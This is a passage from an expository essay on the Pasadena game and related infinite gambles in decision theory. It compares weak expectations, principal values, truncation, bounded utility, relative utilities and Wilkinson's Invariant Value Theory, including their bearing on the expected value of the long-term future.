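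In a run of n plays, the chance that at least one payoff is larger than n in size is about 63%, however long the run is. Playing for longer does not make the average payoff more predictable. Because large gains and large losses are about equally common, a standard limit theorem implies that after many plays the average is about as likely to be above ln 2 as below it, but about half the time it will be more than 1.6 units from ln 2. Someone who pays 0.9 per play has only about a 54% chance of ending up behind, whereas in the Pasadena game that chance approaches 100%. Gwiazda's rule therefore gives values to some games in which the average payoff never becomes likely to be close to the value.

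The symmetric St Petersburg game, with its matching gains and losses of 4, 8, 16 and so on, is a further problem because it has a principal value but no weak expectation. Every truncated mean is 0, so the principal value is 0. The game has no finite weak expectation because x times the probability of a gain or loss larger than x keeps moving between 2 and 4. It has no infinite one because the average is as likely to be above any number k as below −k.

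If we add one unit to every payoff, this principal value no longer exists, and Gwiazda's rule also fails. For example, a truncation limit of 1,024 then includes a loss of 1,023 but excludes the matching gain of 1,025, and the unmatched loss lowers the truncated mean by almost one unit.

If a game has a weak expectation, its tails are thin enough that adding one unit to every payoff always raises the principal value by exactly one. The addition can put a gain and a loss on opposite sides of the limit only if their sizes are within one unit of it. Such payoffs contribute at most about the limit times the probability of a payoff at least that large, and thin tails make this product approach zero as the limit grows.

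Easwaran identified a less demanding condition that also prevents the problem, which Meacham calls stable tails. Thin tails require x times the probability of a payoff larger than x to go to zero as x grows, while stable tails require only that the difference between this product's values just below and just above a given payoff size goes to zero as that size grows. In the symmetric St Petersburg game, the product falls from about 4 to 2 at every payoff size, so the tails are not stable. In the game with payoffs 2, −3, 4, −5 and so on, the product stays close to 1 on both sides, so the tails are stable but not thin. Adding one unit to every payoff in this game raises its principal value to 1 + ln 2.

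If we accept principal values only when the tails are stable, we can still value many games that have no weak expectation. Meacham mentions Paul Bartha's Arroyo game as a case that Easwaran's later method handles correctly and his earlier one does not. Wilkinson describes two more in *The Unexpected Value of the Future*. The Agnesi game can pay any real number, and its payoffs follow the Cauchy distribution, which is symmetric around zero. The average of a million plays is exactly as spread out as a single play. The Aquila game is also symmetric, but its extreme payoffs are even more likely. Neither game has a weak expectation, but both have stable tails and a principal value of 0.

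Wilkinson thinks 0 is the right value for the Aquila game because every possible gain is exactly as likely as a loss of the same size. This symmetry argument doesn't apply to a lopsided game, such as the one with payoffs 2, −3, 4, −5.

Meacham reports that Easwaran said he was agnostic about the wider method, because he had no principled argument for the move to principal values. Meacham finds it plausible and adopts it, so his theory requires an agent to play the Pasadena game if the alternative is to receive nothing. But he has no principled argument for it either, and he tells sceptics that they can keep the rest of his theory without it.

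## Does the number say what the game is worth?

Gwiazda's sum, the weak expectation and the principal value all give ln 2, about 0.69, for the Pasadena game. This agreement doesn't show that a player should pay up to that amount for one play, because the standard axioms of decision theory are consistent with any finite values for the Pasadena, Altadena and St Petersburg games. Terrence Fine showed this in 2008, as Hájek and Nover report in *Complex Expectations*.

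The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) lists four axioms for preferences between gambles. Completeness requires an agent to rank any two gambles. Transitivity requires an agent who prefers A to B and B to C to prefer A to C. Continuity requires that if B ranks between A and C, some mixture of A and C is equally as good as B. Independence requires that mixing two gambles with the same third gamble, in the same proportion, leaves their ranking unchanged.

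These axioms make the value of a mixture the weighted average of the values of its parts. Someone who values the Pasadena game at a million must therefore value a 50% chance of playing it and a 50% chance of nothing at half a million. These valuations are odd but consistent. No finite mixture of gambles with ordinary expected values produces the Pasadena game, so the values of those gambles do not determine its value.

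The same freedom allows an agent to prefer the Pasadena game to the Altadena game, which pays one unit more whatever the coin does. Hájek and Nover conclude that the standard theory must be wrong, and they call for new axioms. Allowing this preference is worse than leaving a question open, which axioms may do without being false. Adding dominance as an axiom would forbid the preference but still allow values of 1,000 for Pasadena and 1,001 for Altadena, so choosing ln 2 for Pasadena takes some further principle.

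### Simulations and impossible games

In his 2014 reply, Hájek calls Gwiazda's and Nicholas Smith's solutions revisionist. He discusses what simulations of infinite games can show, and what role idealisation and very small probabilities should play in decision theory.

Simulations are weak evidence that the game is worth ln 2. The average over a million simulated plays is usually close to 0.69, which is about ln 2, but a simulation hardly ever reaches the later payoffs that make the sum depend on the order of its terms. Suppose we change the rules so that every payoff from toss 61 onwards is a gain. The new game has infinite expected value, because the expected losses now have a finite total and the expected gains do not. The chance that any of a million plays gets as far as toss 61 is less than one in a trillion, so a simulation would almost certainly give the same results for both games.

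Easwaran can answer that his case rests on a theorem that covers the whole game and gives different values for the two versions, ln 2 for the original and infinity for the altered one. But the theorem distinguishes them only by describing what happens after far more plays than anyone could complete.

Perhaps decision theory doesn't have to assign the Pasadena game a value, since no casino could pay unlimited prizes. Wilkinson quotes Hájek's description of the game as "a highly idealised thought experiment about a physically impossible game".

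Gwiazda could reply that his number, ln 2, is close to the value of games that a casino could run. But this depends on both sides having the same limit on what they can pay, so realistic games support ln 2 only if we have already decided to treat gains and losses alike. If the rules cap payments by either side at a million units, the game has an ordinary expected value of 0.69. If they cap the casino's payments at a trillion and the player's at a thousand, the expected value is about 1.25. If we raise both limits and keep the casino's at the fourth power of the player's, the values approach 1.39.

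Smith's own solution is a decision method called Truncation. *Is Evaluative Compositionality a Requirement of Rationality?* (Smith 2014) bases it on the argument that rationality does not require anyone to take account of outcomes of arbitrarily low probability. A player who ignores every outcome less probable than one in a thousand has nine outcomes left, and their weighted payoffs add up to 0.75 in any order. With a threshold of one in a million, nineteen outcomes remain and the total is 0.72, so the result depends on the threshold chosen. Smith accepts a limited violation of evaluative compositionality, the principle that the values and probabilities of a gamble's outcomes determine its value. Gwiazda's rule respects that principle, since it uses only payoffs and probabilities.

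### From many plays to one

Easwaran concludes that the weak expectation should also guide a single play, because someone who keeps paying more than that to play will very probably end up behind.

In a single play, the price makes little difference to the chance of coming out ahead. The smallest gain is 2, so a player has a two-in-three chance of coming out ahead whether the price is 0.10 or 1.90. This is also true of many ordinary bets, but the case for valuing those at their expected value doesn't rest only on the long run. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes long-run arguments for maximising expected utility, which have somewhat fallen out of favour, from arguments based on the axioms. Anyone who doubts the long-run arguments can still use the axioms to value an ordinary bet. Fine's result rules this out for the Pasadena game, so Easwaran's argument has to rely on the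 long run alone.

Alexander (2011), in *Expectations and choiceworthiness*, uses a modified Pasadena game to argue that the weak expectation can be a very poor measure of what one play is worth. He concludes that nobody should value a single play by its weak expectation without considering further information.

A game other than Alexander's shows how large the gap can be. It keeps the sizes and probabilities of the Pasadena payoffs, but the player loses if the first heads comes on any of the first 40 tosses and wins if it comes on any toss from 41 to 7,941. After that, losses and gains alternate. The early losses contribute −4.28, and the long run of gains brings the total up to about 1, which is the weak expectation. Yet the chance of winning a single play is about one in a trillion. Over a billion plays, the player would typically lose about 4 units per play. The average payoff is likely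 to be close to 1 only after a number of plays with more than 2,000 digits.

Paying 0.9 for this game seems foolish, but this is as much a problem for expected value as for weak expectations. If we replace every payoff after toss 7,941 with zero, the game has an ordinary expected value of about 1 and is just as bad in practice. Anyone who accepts expected value for ordinary gambles therefore already has to accept that a game this bad can be worth paying 0.9 for. Unlike a defender of weak expectations, though, a defender of expected value can appeal to the axioms.

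Sprenger and Heesen object to the inference itself. After many plays, the average is close to ln 2 with probability, say, 99.9%. They argue that this can guide a choice only if the player may neglect the remaining 0.1%. But a player who may neglect improbable results could choose to neglect just the worst ones. Replacing the lowest 0.1% of possible averages with zero leaves a gamble with limited losses and unlimited gains, whose expected value is infinite. Replacing the highest 0.1% instead makes the expected value minus infinity.

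The obvious reply is to neglect very high and very low averages evenly. Sprenger and Heesen say this begs the question because it assumes a privileged way to neglect outcomes, much as Gwiazda assumes a privileged order. Easwaran could also correctly reply that his theorem discards no outcomes and only describes where the average will probably be, but he would still have to explain why a near-certain result should outweigh rare payoffs large enough to leave the expected value undefined.

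Sprenger and Heesen do find a use for weak expectations if utility is bounded. They treat the payoffs as money and suppose that each agent's utility rises with money but stays between a minimum and a maximum. To support these bounds, they use the economist Robert Aumann's argument that an agent with unbounded utility would give up a long and happy life for a tiny chance of something even better, losing everything otherwise, which no rational agent would do.

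If utility is bounded, every game has an expected utility, but agents may still disagree about a game's price, which Sprenger and Heesen define as the sure sum that is exactly as good as the game. Suppose one agent's utility for an amount x is x/(1 + |x|), where |x| is the size of x, and another's is x/(100 + |x|). The first values one play of the Pasadena game at about 0.29 and the second at about 0.68. Sprenger and Heesen prove that, as the number of plays grows, the prices that such agents put on the average payoff all approach the weak expectation, which is ln 2 for the Pasadena game. The theorem doesn't extend to the total payoff, and Sprenger and Heesen see nothing irrational in disagreement over a single play.

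This explains well why ln 2 seems right, but it doesn't support ln 2 as the price of one play. It also changes the problem, since Nover and Hájek stated the payoffs in utility. If utility is bounded, Gwiazda's rule is unnecessary.

### Lotteries with two stages

Vallentyne and Lauwers mention in a footnote that Lauwers has a reservation about weak expectations. It concerns compound lotteries, in which a first lottery determines which second lottery the player faces.

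A two-stage version of the Pasadena game shows why someone might hesitate. Suppose the casino tosses the coin in secret and then tells the player only which group the result belongs to. The first group contains tosses 1, 3 and 2, the second contains 5, 7 and 4, the third contains 9, 11 and 6, and so on. Each group has two gains and one loss. Once the player knows the group, they face an ordinary bet with three outcomes. Its expected value is 0.95 in the first group, 0.91 in the second, 1.96 in the third, and higher with every later group.

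This game has exactly the same payoffs and probabilities as the Pasadena game, which both Gwiazda and Easwaran value at 0.69. But whatever the casino announces, the player will hold a bet worth more than 0.9, so it is natural to conclude that the whole game is worth at least 0.9. Multiplying the value of each group by its probability gives only positive numbers, so their total is the same in any order, 1.5 ln 2 or about 1.04.

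They could respond that other groupings give other results. If each group has one gain and two losses, every group again has a positive value, and the same reasoning makes the game worth 0.35. No single number agrees with both groupings, so replacing ln 2 with another number would not remove the conflict. It affects every rule that bases a game's value on its payoffs and probabilities alone.

### Comparing games without valuing each one

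Perhaps a theory can compare games without giving each of them a value. Mark Colyvan proposed this in 2008. His relative expected utility subtracts one option's payoff from the other's in each state, multiplies the difference by the probability of the state, and adds up the results:

REU(A, B) = Σ p(s) × [u(A in s) − u(B in s)]

Here s is a state, p(s) is its probability, and u is the utility of the payoff. Option A is at least as good as option B when the sum is zero or more. The Altadena game pays one unit more than the Pasadena game in every state, so the sum is 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + ... Since all its terms are positive, it equals 1 in any order.

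A player can't use Colyvan's method to decide whether to pay 0.9 for the Pasadena game, because subtracting a sure payoff from each Pasadena payoff leaves a game that still has no expected value. Vallentyne and Lauwers therefore compare games by the weak expectation of their difference. They describe a combined game that pays the St Petersburg prize plus the Pasadena payoff for the same toss. The difference between the combined game and the St Petersburg game is the Pasadena game, so they judge the combined game to be better by ln 2. If we also assume that an option that always pays zero is worth zero, we can value a single game by comparing it with that option, and the Pasadena game's value is then ln 2, the disputed number.

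Comparing options state by state can also imply that two gambles are not equally good when they seem to be. Vallentyne and Lauwers split each St Petersburg outcome into two equally probable states. One gamble pays 4, 0, 8, 0, 16, 0 and so on in these states, and another pays 0, 4, 0, 8, 0, 16 and so on. Both offer the same chance of every payoff, but the differences between them are 4, −4, 8, −8 and so on, which have no weak expectation. Vallentyne and Lauwers accept that neither gamble is better and that the two are not equally good. Meacham avoids this by arranging each gamble's payoffs from worst to best before comparing them, which makes every difference zero.

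Bartha (2016), in *Making Do Without Expectations*, proves that some games like the Pasadena game lack even a weak expectation, so requiring agents to follow weak expectations would still give them no guidance on those games. He proposes relative utilities, which compare two options A and B by how much better each is than a third option Z. For options with finite values, the relative utility of A to B is (u(A) − u(Z)) / (u(B) − u(Z)). If A, B and Z are worth 6, 4 and 0, the relative utility is 1.5.

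Bartha's theory keeps the standard axioms except continuity. This helps with a problem due to Hájek and Smithson, in which someone chooses between pizza and Chinese food, and either choice brings some chance of playing the Pasadena game. Neither option has an expected value. But if the chance is the same for both, the independence axiom implies that the option with the better meal is better, and the person doesn't need to value the game.

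Colyvan and Hájek, in *Making Ado Without Expectations*, conclude that relative expectations and relative utilities each help but that neither solves all the problems. Someone choosing between a single play of the Pasadena game and a fixed sum still needs something close to a price for the game.

### The value of the future

Wilkinson argues in *The Unexpected Value of the Future* that such choices may also arise in real life. On the moral views he considers, the value of an outcome is the total value of all the lives in it, whenever they occur, and the best option is the one with the highest expected total. If the future as a whole has no expected value, no option can ever rank above another on these views.

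One argument for this is that someone might someday play a Pasadena game with moral stakes, and any positive probability of that makes the expected value undefined. Wilkinson does not find the argument decisive, since we may know that no one will ever play such a game.

Wilkinson puts more weight on a model of the distant future. As the universe expands, groups of civilisations become so isolated that no disaster can reach them all. Each group, independently of the others, is at least as likely to found a new group as to die out. The total value depends on how many years all the groups last, and in the simplest version life is as likely to be bad on average as good. Wilkinson represents the result by the Aquila game, in which the chance that the total's absolute value exceeds x falls only in proportion to 1/√x. As x increases, x times that chance grows without limit, so the tails are far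 from thin.

Wilkinson admits that the model is speculative, but any positive probability that it is true is enough to leave the whole future without an expected value. Someone who accepts Smith's view of small probabilities could ignore the model as too improbable.

Weak expectations do not help here, because the average payoff of repeated Aquila games becomes more spread out as the number of games grows. Colyvan's method, with payoffs matched from worst to best, can rank saving a child today above doing nothing, if the distant future is otherwise the same. It cannot compare options that change the probability of human extinction, because they change the probability of the Aquila game. Wilkinson grants in a footnote that Easwaran's later principal values can handle such cases, so his objection is to weak expectations.

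His own proposal, Invariant Value Theory, arranges an option's possible results from worst to best. It cuts off the same small probability ε at each end, works out the expected value of what is left, and lets ε shrink to zero:

IV(O) = lim ∫ v(P) dP, with P running from ε to 1 − ε, as ε → 0

Here v(P) is the result that lies a fraction P of the way along the distribution, so v(0.5) is the median. The theory agrees with weak expectations wherever they exist, so it gives ln 2 for the Pasadena game. It gives 0 for the Aquila game, because the two ends cancel at every ε. For games that lean towards good or bad futures, the totals can grow without limit, so Wilkinson applies the same cut to the difference between two options.

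Gwiazda adds payoffs outwards from zero, while Wilkinson works outwards from the median. Starting from the median removes a weakness of Gwiazda's rule, which gives no answer for the symmetric St Petersburg game with one unit added to every payoff. The added unit also raises the median by 1, so the game's invariant value is 1.

The order may still seem arbitrary, since one could start a third of the way along and move twice as fast towards the top as towards the bottom. Wilkinson answers that only his order always values a symmetric option at its centre. This is a good reason to use it for symmetric options. The Pasadena game is not symmetric, so the argument applies to it only if we also assume that the same order should be used for every game.

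The extended version of the theory also violates independence. Wilkinson (2024), in *Flummoxing expectations*, proves that any theory that satisfies independence must violate at least one of a group of other conditions, which he finds no less plausible than independence.

If the future resembles an Aquila game that leans towards good outcomes, the theory also ranks any increase in the probability of that future, however slight, above any finite benefit to people alive today. Wilkinson says this may be counterintuitive but suspects that every faithful extension of expected value theory has the same consequence. Bounded utility, which Sprenger and Heesen recommend, avoids it because a slight change in probability can then change expected utility only slightly.
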